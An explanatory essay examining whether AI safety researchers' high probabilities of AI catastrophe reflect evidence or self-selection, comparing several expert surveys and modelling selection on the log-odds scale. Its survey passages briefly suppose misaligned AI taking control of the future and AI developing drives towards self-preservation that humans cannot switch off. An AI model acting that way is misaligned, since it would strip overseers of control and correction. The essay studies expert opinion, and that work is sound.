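# Do high AI risk estimates from safety researchers reflect evidence or self-selection?

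## What a probability of catastrophe is and how selection can distort a survey

People who work on AI safety give much higher probabilities of an AI-caused catastrophe than machine learning researchers in general do. They often chose that work because they already thought the danger was serious.

P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. In February 2026 the median among 59 safety leaders was 25%, according to *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, "AGI" for artificial general intelligence). A large 2023 survey of machine learning authors found medians of roughly 5 to 10%. Safety researchers may give higher numbers because they have learned something from the evidence that others have missed, because the field attracts people who would have given a high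 number anyway, or partly for both reasons.

### What the number means

A p(doom) of 25% is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly a person believes that advanced AI will end civilisation. It is not a frequency, because there are no past cases to count. Someone with this p(doom) considers that outcome as likely as blindly drawing a red ball from an urn in which 25 of the 100 balls are red.

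A single outcome cannot show a probability estimate to be wrong unless the estimate was 0 or 100%. Only a long run of forecasts can do that, because about a quarter of the events a forecaster gives a 25% chance should happen. Superforecasters earned their name through a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions, but no one has such a record on human extinction.

The event also needs a definition, and three are in use. Extinction means that no humans are left. Permanent disempowerment means that humans lose control over their future and never regain it, though they may well survive. Existential catastrophe means either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as an endless worldwide tyranny, even one run by humans.

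Extinction cannot be more likely than either of the other two outcomes, because it is one way of losing control and one way of losing all potential. Those two overlap, but each can happen without the other. The safety leaders answered the question "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?", and several commented that disempowerment need not be a catastrophe. One would not count a future in which humans' considered preferences still had a major influence. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, and added that such a future might still have value. The question also did not mention AI, and at least one respondent was thinking mostly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

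The same person can give very different probabilities depending on which outcome a survey asks about. In the comments under the survey, Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks a takeover would lead to literal extinction within the following 300 years about a quarter of the time. Multiplying the two gives about a 9% chance of extinction from such a takeover. The 35% and 9% describe different events, so the gap between them is not a framing effect, which is a change in answers caused only by a question's wording or format.

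Time limits and conditions also change the estimate. A person might think there is a 50% chance that someone builds AGI this century, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if that happens. That person should put the chance of catastrophe this century at 10%, leaving aside catastrophes that don't require AGI.

### Averages, odds and log-odds

Suppose five people answer 1%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 90%. The median, the middle answer, is 10%. The mean, the sum divided by five, is 27.2%, mostly because of the one person at 90%. High answers also raised the mean among safety leaders. Their mean was 34.1%, nine points above their median, and nine of the 59 answered 70% or more. Neither the mean nor the median shows the dispersion, which is how widely estimates within a group differ.

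Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not, p/(1−p). A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and 25% is odds of 1 to 3. Odds are useful because of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the catastrophe is coming, divided by the probability of seeing it if not. If all five people see evidence with a ratio of 3, the person at 10% goes from odds of 1:9 to 3:9, which is 25%. The person at 1% ends up just under 3%, and the person at 90% at a little over 96%. These changes look very different in percentage points, but everyone's log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), rise by the same amount, ln 3 or about 1.1. The effects of independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale.

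On the log-odds scale, a median of 25% is 1.1 units above a median of 10% and 1.8 units above a median of 5%. If the questions were comparable and evidence alone explained the gap, safety researchers would need to have seen evidence three to six times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in a safe one. That is a lot of evidence, but not an absurd amount for people who study the subject full time.

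### Who the two groups are

Safety researchers work mainly on preventing catastrophic outcomes from AI, whether through technical research, strategy or governance. Machine learning researchers publish at the main AI conferences and journals, whatever they think about risk. Many people belong to both groups, and surveyors define the groups to suit their own purposes. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) compared safety researchers, AI researchers and AI engineers. It counted respondents as experts if they had graduate-level coursework in machine learning or one year of professional experience with it, even if they had never published a paper.

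The AI safety field began outside machine learning, in a small circle in the early 2000s around people such as the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that AI smarter than humans might destroy humanity. Joining them meant taking seriously a claim that most computer scientists ignored. Effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, later brought in money and recruits. The field now has staff at universities and the leading AI companies, and many of them arrived by other routes, but the people who built it believed the risk was serious before they began working on it.

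### Five filters and a learning effect

A selection effect is a distortion that occurs when who ends up in a sample depends on what the survey is meant to measure. It is called self-selection when it results from people's own choices, such as whether to enter a field, stay in it or answer a survey. There are at least five points where selection can occur in going from everyone who could have an opinion on AI risk to a published median.

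The obvious form of selection is in who enters the field. A person who puts the risk at one in a million has little reason to spend a career on it. Entry can also change the comparison group, because when an alarmed machine learning researcher moves into safety work and stops publishing elsewhere, a high estimate moves from that group to the safety group.

Survey results also depend on who stays in the field. Someone who joins with an estimate of 20%, reads for two years and comes down to 1% will probably look for other work, and the next survey of the field will then leave out her new estimate. This matters because a test of the arguments should include people who studied them and became less worried. Departures can also lower the survey's average, if people who have given up hope quit.

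Invitations are the next source of selection. The safety leaders were attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in the field run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. One critic in the comments guessed that the cluster of people invited represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety, and complained that the organisers had recommended memos to attendees before polling them. The organiser who ran the survey agreed that the guests shared an outlook, as expected at an event about existential risk, but doubted that the memos had changed many of their minds. Another commenter said that people who worry about present-day harms from AI tend to call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend.

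Only some of the people who receive a questionnaire fill it in. If their opinions differ from those of the people who don't, the result has non-response bias. The direction of the bias is hard to guess. A machine learning researcher who finds the question silly may delete the email, which would push the median up, but one who finds it upsetting may also delete it, which would push the median down.

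The last filter is whether an estimate gets published. The 59 safety leaders are those who agreed to let the organisers share their answers. This filter is probably much stronger outside surveys, because researchers who put the risk at one in ten thousand seldom write essays about it. But among colleagues who find talk of extinction eccentric, people with high estimates are the ones who keep quiet. The organisers warned that their sample was self-selected and likely to lean towards people who had already concluded that the risks deserved attention.

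All five filters change who is in a group without changing any member's opinion. A learning effect is a change in a person's own estimate caused by studying the evidence and arguments. To detect one, a researcher has to ask the same people before and after they study, because a gap of any size between two groups surveyed on the same day could come from either the filters or learning.

In practice, learning and selection are hard to tell apart. Suppose a student starts with an estimate of 2%, spends a year studying the arguments, reaches 30% and only then applies for a job in safety. A survey of the field will find that she was already worried on her first day, which looks like selection, even though the arguments changed her mind before she applied. Estimates can also change through deference, when a person adopts someone else's number because she trusts that person's judgment. A newcomer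 who moves from 5% to 25% this way has changed her mind without contributing any new evidence.

### The case of philosophers of religion

Philosophers have a similar gap and have studied its causes more closely. In the first PhilPapers survey, a poll of professional philosophers whose results David Bourget and David Chalmers published in 2014, 72.3% of specialists in philosophy of religion were theists, compared with 11.6% of other respondents. De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, compared that result with two later surveys. In one, 73.1% of specialists and 23.9% of other philosophers were theists; in the other, 60.5% and 15% were.

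A theist can say that the people who know the arguments best find them convincing, while an atheist can say that believers go into philosophy of religion to think about their faith. To find out whether belief or specialisation came first, De Cruz recruited philosophers of religion through a mailing list and blogs, asked them open questions, and analysed 139 responses. Asked why they had specialised, 43.9% named a religious upbringing, a religious identity or experience, or both. About a third named philosophical interest, and only 7.2% named a wish to spread or defend their views. Eleven of the 85 current theists had once been atheists or agnostics, and 12 of the 33 current atheists and agnostics had once been believers. In the whole sample, 17 people had gone from belief to non-belief, often as undergraduates, and 13 had gone the other way.

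Those figures seem to suggest that study, if anything, weakens belief. Rasmussen (2022), in *Does Studying Philosophy Make You an Atheist?*, interpreted them the opposite way. Because the field had far more theists than non-theists to begin with, he compared the rates at which each group changed their minds. Of the 85 theists, 17 (20%) moved away from theism, while 13 of the 33 non-theists (39%) moved towards it. By that measure, non-theists were almost twice as likely to move towards theism as theists were to move away from it.

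His denominators are off, because 85 and 33 are the sizes of the groups after people had switched. Before anyone switched, there were 86 believers, of whom 12 left (14%), and 32 non-believers, of whom 11 became believers (34%). His point about rates still holds, but he does not mention that the changes of mind nearly cancelled out, leaving 85 believers where there had been 86. Most of the theists in the sample had always been theists, and the field had a surplus of theists before anyone switched.

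Selection also makes the rates less informative than they look. An atheist who finds the arguments for God weak will usually go and work on something else, and so won't be counted among the specialists who remained non-believers, while one who finds them convincing has a new reason to specialise. This alone would make conversion to theism look common among specialists. The rates may also hide an effect of learning, if studying the arguments helped believers keep a faith they would otherwise have lost in graduate school. A survey of people now in the field cannot show whether this happened.

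None of this shows that the theists are wrong. De Cruz considers a Christian philosopher who learns that his upbringing steered him into the subject. She applies the philosopher Katia Vavova's principle that people should revise a belief when they learn of a good independent reason to think they are mistaken. De Cruz argues that the origin of his interest is not such a reason, because it does not show that he reasons badly. She warns that a field full of like-minded people can give its members a false sense of consensus, but she is more troubled that philosophers with similar backgrounds have left many religious views unexamined. The counterpart in AI safety would be the paths to a good outcome that no one has made a career of working out.

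De Cruz's argument works for an insider who has weighed the arguments for himself, but much less well for an outsider who wants to use the headcount as evidence. Astrologers believe in astrology far more than astronomers do, and climate scientists are surer than the general public that humans are warming the planet. In both cases the specialists are more convinced than outsiders, but the astrologers are wrong and the climate scientists are right. If such a gap is about as likely to appear when the specialists are mistaken as when they are correct, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the logarithm of that ratio, which is the amount the gap should add to anyone's log-odds, is close to zero.

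## What safety researchers and machine learning researchers answered

The size of the gap depends on which surveys one compares. Safety researchers have estimated the probability of catastrophe in at least three surveys since 2020, with headline medians ranging from 10% to 30%. The median estimates from machine learning authors in 2022 and 2023 were 5% or 10%.

### Safety leaders in 2026

The 59 leaders from the 2026 Summit on Existential Security gave the most recent safety figures, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34.1%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Half were between 14% and 50%, and answers in the twenties were the most common. The organisers gave no response rate.

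The leaders also estimated when AGI would arrive. The organisers defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The median year by which the leaders gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving was 2033. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so timing accounts for about 6% of the variation in the risk estimates.

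Some of the 25% may have little to do with AI escaping human control, because each respondent had to decide whether life under a permanent dictatorship counts as "human disempowerment". Forty-three of the 59 wanted more effort on preventing takeovers by humans who use AI, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On average they leaned slightly towards less effort on preventing takeovers by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend.

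### Safety researchers in 2020 and 2021

For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote to 135 researchers in August 2020. Most worked at leading safety and governance organisations, and 75 (56%) replied. The median respondent put the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time, at 10%, and the mean was 23%. For the next 50 years, the median was 5% and the mean was 12%.

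The definition covered any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. It included a nuclear war that would not have happened without AI, and a future in which people survive but use AI so badly that they fall permanently and drastically short of their potential.

The poll was mainly meant to find out which kind of catastrophe researchers thought most likely. Clarke and colleagues asked them to assume that one had happened and to divide the probability among its possible causes. The median respondent gave a total of 50% to three scenarios in which misaligned AI systems take control of the future. The rest went to war, deliberate misuse and unlisted causes. Respondents generally had little confidence in these figures, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about the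 odds of a fair die).

Nine months later, *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reported much higher estimates. Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 of them (38%) answered. Both questions were about the probability that the future will be "drastically less" valuable than it could have been, each with a different cause. For too little technical research on AI safety, the median estimate was 20% and the mean about 30%. For AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended, the median was 30% and the mean about 40%.

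These answers were still lower than Bensinger had expected. He had predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five organisations would assign a probability above 10% to an event close to the one in his research question. Of the 19 respondents in that group, 11 (58%) did.

### Why the two polls disagreed

The 2020 question drew much lower answers than either of Bensinger's, even though it covered more causes by including misuse and war.

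Bensinger's description of the bad outcome is part of the explanation. One respondent, who answered 20% to both questions, was unsure whether "drastically less" included a future far better than the present but well short of what was possible, or only something like the destruction of the world, and tried to choose a number between the two readings. Another answered 50% to the question about deployers' intentions but thought a narrower reading would lower this to about 15%. The 2020 poll used the term "existential catastrophe", which sounds graver, and some people may have taken it to mean extinction despite the definition supplied.

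The two polls also reached different people. Bensinger works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and whose researchers are among the most pessimistic in the field. Five of the 27 people who told him their affiliation worked there, compared with one of 43 in the 2020 poll. Bensinger also invited staff of OpenAI and DeepMind, while the 2020 list had more small governance groups. But the larger share of MIRI staff does not fully explain the higher estimates. Excluding them and the 17 people who gave no affiliation lowers the mean for the question about deployers' intentions from about 40% to 28%, close to the 2020 poll's 23%, but lowers the median only from 30% to 26%, still far above the 2020 poll's 10%.

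The answer format may also explain some of the difference between the two polls. Bensinger's respondents typed in a number, while respondents to the 2020 poll chose from a list of 33 options ranging from 0.0001% to 100%. Fourteen of the options were below 10%, only two were above 90%, and the middle option was 20%. People often take the range of options as a hint about what a normal answer is, so this list may have encouraged low estimates. It also let people with low estimates answer more precisely, which is a good reason to design a list that way. Neither poll assigned the two formats at random, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the list.

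Bensinger also warned that his respondents may have wanted to please him or been influenced by his views, since many knew he thought the risk was high. He did find that people who received the questions late replied at about the same rate as those who received them early. MIRI staff made up 19% of the respondents who named an affiliation, only slightly more than their 15% share of the people he had invited.

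### Machine learning authors in 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the best-known series of surveys of machine learning researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 and 2023 rounds. In 2022 the group wrote to a random half of the people who had published the previous year at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, and got 738 responses (17%). In 2023 it wrote to everyone it could find who had published at any of six leading venues. It had 18,459 working email addresses and got 2,778 responses (15%).

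In 2023, each respondent to the part on extinction saw one of three questions. The general wording was about the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The control wording covered the same outcome, but only if it results from humans' inability to control advanced AI. The 100-year wording limited the general question to the next 100 years.

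An earlier version of the paper under the same title, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), gives the figures for each wording. For the general wording, the median was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and 47% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. The control wording describes a narrower event, but its answers were higher, with a median of 10%, a mean of 19.4%, and 51% giving at least 10%. For the 100-year wording, the median was 5%, the mean was 14.4%, and 41% gave at least 10%.

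Respondents also assigned probabilities, totalling 100%, to five possible long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", from extremely good to extremely bad. The surveyors defined the term as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked respondents to assume that such machines will exist at some point. They gave human extinction as an example of an extremely bad effect. The median probability for the extremely bad category was 5% and the mean was 9%. Thirty-eight per cent of respondents gave it at least 10%, and one in ten gave it at least 25%.

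As with the safety leaders, a minority of very high answers raised the means, in most cases to two or three times the medians. The typical machine learning author sees a small risk, but a large minority sees a much higher one. For the 100-year wording, the median was 5% and the middle half of the answers spanned 19.9 percentage points, so the most worried quarter of authors gave at least about 20%.

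In both years, the surveyors asked machine learning authors the general and control wordings of the extinction question, and the answers hardly changed. The median stayed at 5% for the general wording and 10% for the control wording, while the means went from 15.7% to 16.2% and from 20.5% to 19.4%. The average chance authors gave to an extremely bad long-run effect fell from 14% to 9%. Yet over the same period, which included the release of ChatGPT, the year by which they saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047.

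Grace and colleagues compare their results with those of other surveys, which differed somewhat. In a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and others, 524 of 2,652 machine learning authors answered the question about long-run effects, and their median probability for extremely bad effects was only 2%. In 2022 Julian Michael and others asked computational linguistics researchers whether decisions by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey drew 327 participants from a target population of 6,323, and 36% of them agreed.

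### The people who did not reply

About 85% of the machine learning authors who received an invitation in 2023 did not respond, so non-response bias could be large.

Grace and colleagues tried to limit this bias in advance. They offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, after a pilot in which offering the money led to a much higher response rate than offering nothing. They described the subject only as the future of AI progress, so that recipients could not easily decide whether to respond based on their views about extinction. Recipients could still have guessed that the survey asked about extinction, because the emails linked to earlier surveys in the series, which the press had covered widely.

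Afterwards, the survey team looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average recipient, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. Most of these traits had no clear connection with how people expected advanced AI to turn out. Academics and industry researchers had the same median, 5%, on the extinction questions. Women expected less extreme outcomes in both directions, but they made up only about a tenth of each sample. Correcting the balance of jobs, sexes and citations would therefore have changed the medians little.

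On average, 96% of those who saw an opinion question answered it. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so campaigners on either side probably did not dominate the sample.

These checks are good by the standards of expert surveys, but they compare people's careers and backgrounds. They would miss a difference in worry between two academics of the same age, sex and citation count if one answered and the other deleted the email. If 47% of the 15% who responded give at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, they make up 7% of everyone invited. The true share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere between 7% and 92%, though the extremes are very unlikely because the invitation revealed so little. Comparing people who replied at once with people who needed several reminders would narrow the range.

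Much of the selection in the safety polls happened before they went out, because their organisers chose whom to invite from a small field. The polls' higher response rates therefore do not make them more representative.

### Surveys that did not ask for a probability

Severin Field asked both groups the same questions for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published papers at NeurIPS, and 111 responded, about 10%. Most of the safety researchers in his sample came from the Cambridge fellowship programme where he was working. He asked respondents to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), but did not ask them for a probability of catastrophe.

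The groups disagreed strongly about whether people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry researchers 3.57. They also disagreed about whether humans can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, with averages of 1.29, 2.93 and 2.71 in the same order. Their answers were similar on whether advanced AI will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, with averages of 3.71, 3.35 and 3.36.

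The safety group was very small, however, probably seven people, since every one of its averages is a whole number of sevenths (1.57 is 11/7 and 4.71 is 33/7). The survey confirms that a gap exists when everyone answers the same questions, but so few people from around one fellowship cannot show how large it is across the whole field.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, published in March 2026, a month after the safety leaders' survey. They object to asking for probabilities of catastrophe because, they say, such surveys hide the uncertainty and diversity normal in science. Instead, they asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. Only 3% gave existential risks as their main worry.

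This 3% can't be compared directly with the safety leaders' 25%, because the 3% is a share of people and the 25% is a probability. A researcher who sees a 10% chance of extinction may still name misinformation as her main worry, because it is already happening. The AI Impacts respondents held both kinds of view. In 2023, 86% of them thought that AI-generated false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while a catastrophe from a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh of 11 scenarios by the share who called for extreme concern. Yet between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave an outcome as bad as extinction at least a 10% chance. The answers to the open question therefore show that AI researchers seldom think of existential risk first, but not that they consider it improbable.

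Other answers to the AI Impacts survey also suggest moderate concern. In 2023, 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. But 55% thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were due, at least to a large extent, to misunderstandings of AI research. Asked which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35% chose a slower pace than the current one, 27% the current pace and 38% a faster one.

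### The results side by side

| Survey | Date | Responses (rate) | What respondents estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit on Existential Security | Feb 2026 | 59 (–) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% | 34.1% |
| Bensinger | May 2021 | 44 (38%) | Drastically worse future from too little technical safety research | 20% | about 30% |
| | | | Drastically worse future from AI not doing what its deployers intended | 30% | about 40% |
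| Clarke and colleagues | Aug 2020 | 75 (56%) | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10% | 23% |
| | | | The same within 50 years | 5% | 12% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 round | June–Aug 2022 | 738 (17%) | General wording | 5% | 15.7% |
| | | | Control wording | 10% | 20.5% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 round | Oct 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | General wording | 5% | 16.2% |
| | | | Control wording | 10% | 19.4% |
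| | | | 100-year wording | 5% | 14.4% |
| | | | Extremely bad long-run effect, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 5% | 9% |
| Field | published 2025 | 111 (about 10%) | Agreement with nine statements | – | – |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | published Mar 2026 | over 4,000 (–) | Greatest worry, in their own words; 3% named existential risks | – | – |

The rates for the AI Impacts surveys apply to each round as a whole. The surveyors gave different people different questions, so the figures for the three wordings are each based on between 149 and 1,321 answers.

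### How much of the gap remains after matching

The 100-year wording is the closest match to the safety leaders' question, because both concern extinction or permanent disempowerment within roughly a lifetime. The median answer was 25% among safety leaders and 5% among machine learning researchers, a difference of about a factor of six in the odds. The means were closer, at 34.1% and 14.4%, a difference of about a factor of three in the odds.

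The surveys still differ in several ways. The safety leaders could count catastrophes unrelated to AI and disempowerment that was not severe, and both probably widened the gap. The machine learning researchers' question covered a period about 26 years longer, which should have narrowed it. The largest uncertainty comes from the 28 months between the surveys. Machine learning researchers' estimates barely moved between 2022 and 2023, but someone answering in February 2026 had seen far more capable systems than someone answering in October 2023. A new round with the same wording could show a smaller gap, or a larger one if the machine learning researchers found the newer systems reassuring.

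The older safety polls are about as close in time to the 2022 AI Impacts survey, and their main questions set no deadline. The 2020 poll best matches the survey's general wording. Safety researchers gave a median of 10% and a mean of 23%, compared with 5% and 15.7% for machine learning researchers, so the odds based on the medians differ by a factor of only about two. The safety researchers' question defined catastrophe more broadly, which should have raised their answers, but their list of answer options included many low values, which may have lowered them.

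Bensinger's question about AI that does not do what its deployers intended is closest to the control wording. The median answer was 30% to Bensinger's question and 10% to the control wording, and the means were about 40% and 20.5%. The odds based on the medians differ by a factor of nearly four. Part of this difference comes from the wording, because Bensinger's question also covers futures that are drastically worse than they might have been but involve no extinction or disempowerment.

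In all three comparisons, the safety researchers gave higher estimates, with odds two to six times those of the machine learning researchers. But the gap could disappear if the 2020 poll is adjusted to count only the risk of misaligned AI taking control, which its typical respondent put at half of the total. Half of the 10% median is 5%, and half of the 23% mean is between 11% and 12%. Both are below what machine learning authors gave for the control wording in 2022. This calculation is rough, because people with high overall estimates may also have attributed more of the risk to misaligned AI, and some of the unlisted causes may have involved it too. Still, it shows how much the gap depends on which events are counted.

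The gap does not seem to come from different expectations about when powerful AI will arrive. When the surveyors asked machine learning authors to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, their median probability for an extremely bad outcome was still 5%. Most machine learning authors expect better outcomes from such machines than most safety researchers expect.

The two groups' estimates overlap a good deal. None of the 59 safety leaders gave less than 5%, while about half of the machine learning authors answered 5% or less to the 100-year wording of the question. But the most worried quarter of those authors gave higher estimates (about 20% or more) than the least worried quarter of the safety leaders (14% or less).

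## The case that self-selection explains the high estimates

People who think self-selection explains much of the gap would expect the lack of very low answers among the safety leaders. Those who consider the danger negligible seldom make a career of reducing it, so the field's median would be high even if nobody in the field knew more than the people outside it.

A commenter under *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* made this point about the leaders' figures and thought it also applied, to a lesser extent, to their AGI timelines. Someone who expects AGI in the distant future has less reason to work on its safety now. The dates fit that suggestion. The middle half of the leaders' dates for a 50% chance of AGI ran from 2031 to 2036. Another commenter estimated from a graph that the middle half of dates for full automation in the 2023 survey of machine learning authors ran from about 2045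 to beyond 2120. The surveys used different definitions and were 28 months apart, but the second commenter thought the difference in who answered mattered more.

Self-selection can produce high estimates even if nobody reasons badly. Linch Zhang (2021), in *The motivated reasoning critique of effective altruism*, gives an example from cryptocurrency. A friend in the business told him that most start-ups entering the field make sense only if the price of bitcoin rises at least fivefold. Even if people's guesses about the price are right on average, those who go to work in the field will be the ones who guessed high.

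*Selection bias from optimistic experts*, by the group that surveys machine learning authors, AI Impacts, describes the same mechanism in forecasts of human-level AI. The article argues that a person's forecast depends partly on knowledge and partly on other traits, such as general optimism. People who expect fast progress are more likely to go into AI, and those who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it directly. In MIRI's collection of predictions, the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median researcher in the rest of AI.

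AI Impacts argued that selection bias is probably no larger than the gap between two such groups, since there was little reason to expect a bias in the other direction. It also expected most of the bias to be in the smaller group, because a large population hardly changes when a few enthusiasts leave it. Applied to AI risk, this reasoning limits the effect to a factor of about six in the odds and places most of it in the safety field, although machine learning researchers chose their field too. AI Impacts conceded that real expertise could produce the same kind of gap. Estimates of p(doom) rest almost entirely on personal judgement, and AI Impacts noted that selection distorts only forecasts of this kind, not those from a procedure other people can check.

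### A sorting model

A simple model can show whether selection is strong enough to produce a gap of this size. Suppose a population's estimates follow a normal distribution on the log-odds scale, with a median of 5% and a standard deviation of 2, so that about two-thirds of people have estimates between 0.7% and 28%. Suppose also that the people who enter the safety field are a random sample of those with estimates above 10%, and that they learn nothing after entering. All of these inputs are assumptions.

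In log-odds, 5% is −2.94 and 10% is −2.20. The threshold is therefore 0.75 units above the population's median, or 0.37 standard deviations, and 35.4% of a normal distribution lies above that point. Half of these eligible people, 17.7% of the whole population, have higher estimates than the median entrant. The point with 17.7% of a normal distribution above it is 0.926 standard deviations above the middle, so the median entrant's log-odds are:

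−2.94 + 2 × 0.926 = −1.09

That is a probability of 25%, the same as the safety leaders' median, although nobody in the model has any evidence that the rest of the population lacks. Other inputs give other results:

| Standard deviation | Entry threshold | Share of population above threshold | Median among entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 35% | 25% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 31% | 19% |
| 2 | 5% | 50% | 17% |
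| 1.5 | 5% | 50% | 13% |
| 2 | 1% | 80% | 8% |

With a standard deviation of 1.5 or a threshold of 5%, selection alone gives somewhat less than 25%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.4 would make up the difference in the first case, and a ratio of 1.6 would do so in the second. Without selection, the ratio would need to be about 6 to reach 25%.

Self-selection explains much less of the high estimates if the threshold for entering the field is 1%. Someone who cares a great deal about future generations may think that a 1% chance of losing everything justifies working to prevent it, and effective altruists often reason this way. If most entrants reasoned this way, sorting would raise the median only to about 8%, and something else would have to multiply the odds by nearly four to account for the high estimates.

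The 10% threshold is a guess, but the surveys give some idea of the population's spread. The model puts 35% of people above 10%. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of machine learning researchers, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad long-run effect. The model fits less well above 25%, where it puts 18% of people, compared with about one in ten respondents. A standard deviation of 1.5 would fit better there, putting 11% of people above 25%. But answers to the 100-year wording of the extinction question were more spread out, with the top quarter starting at about 20%. For those answers, the model's standard deviation of 2 is, if anything, a little small.

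The sharp threshold is unrealistic, because some people with low estimates do enter the field and most people with high estimates do not. But fairly mild, gradual sorting can produce the same shift. Suppose the chance of entering rises in proportion to the odds implied by a person's risk estimate, raised to some power *k*. The entrants' log-odds then follow the same bell curve as the population's, moved up by *k* times the square of the standard deviation. Moving the median from 5% to 25% requires a shift of 1.85, so with a standard deviation of 2, *k* has to be 0.46. A person at 50% is then only about four times as likely to enter as a person at 5%.

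This shows that selection could be enough to produce the gap, but not that it is the cause. The model has several adjustable inputs, so it is easy to make it match a single median. Matching the whole spread of safety researchers' answers would be a harder test.

The assumption that entrants are a random sample of eligible people also needs some defence, because concern alone does not bring people into the field. When Grace and colleagues described the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI may give people "exactly what you ask for, not what you want", 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Yet respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. Money, skills and taste must also strongly influence who enters the field, and the model works only if these factors are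 largely unrelated to how high an eligible person's estimate is.

Even more depends on why people's estimates differ before they enter the field. The model treats these differences as temperament or chance. But some people may start out above 10% because they have already read the arguments or worked with capable systems, and sorting would then bring better-informed people into the field. Suppose that half of the variance in people's log-odds comes from real information and half from temperament. On average, half of the median entrant's 1.85 extra units would then reflect something she knows. An outsider at 5% who learned only her estimate of 25% should move up by about 0.9 units, to roughly 12%.

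### Selection among arguments

Selection can also affect the arguments about AI risk, so readers don't escape it by ignoring the surveys and studying the arguments themselves. Nuño Sempere, who writes from inside the effective altruism movement and belongs to the forecasting group Samotsvety, makes this point in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023). He argues that a small and intelligent community has spent years producing convincing arguments that AGI is dangerous, while no community has put the same effort into looking for arguments that it isn't.

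Sempere quotes a member of his group who compared the situation to Christian apologetics. There are many more full-time apologists than full-time opponents, so the balance of arguments can look one-sided even to a fair-minded reader. The same may happen when a neuroscientist or a machine learning engineer hears the case for AI risk, finds it unconvincing and goes back to her own work. Any objection she raises will probably be weak, and the safety community will have a good answer to it. If she had spent years developing the objection, it might have become much stronger.

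Something similar can happen to predictions people make in passing. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* contains a thought experiment in which ten people write books about the year 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 write about it, and the others have no reason to mention it. Someone who collected predictions from the ten books would find only the early ones, even though every author was honest.

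Sempere recounts that people who are very worried about AI sometimes remark that each newcomer rejects the case for a different reason, and that they can persuade the newcomer by addressing that reason. This can happen even if the counterarguments together outweigh the case. Suppose the arguments for high risk have a combined likelihood ratio of 6, and there are ten independent counterarguments with a ratio of 3/4 each. A newcomer who starts at 5% and knows one counterargument will be at 19% after hearing the case. Someone who starts at 5% and knows all ten will be below 2%. Ten newcomers who each know a different counterargument could therefore all become more worried without hearing the other nine.

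A commenter who worked in research communications at MIRI thought the problem was much smaller than this. He argued that people have debated AI risk for a long time, and that an imbalance of effort matters far less when they are looking for the thousandth argument than for the tenth. Readers can also examine the arguments, he said, and he pointed to a list of reasons for optimism that he had written in 2018. Another commenter pointed out that MIRI paid him to do research communications, while there was no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" paying people to argue the other side.

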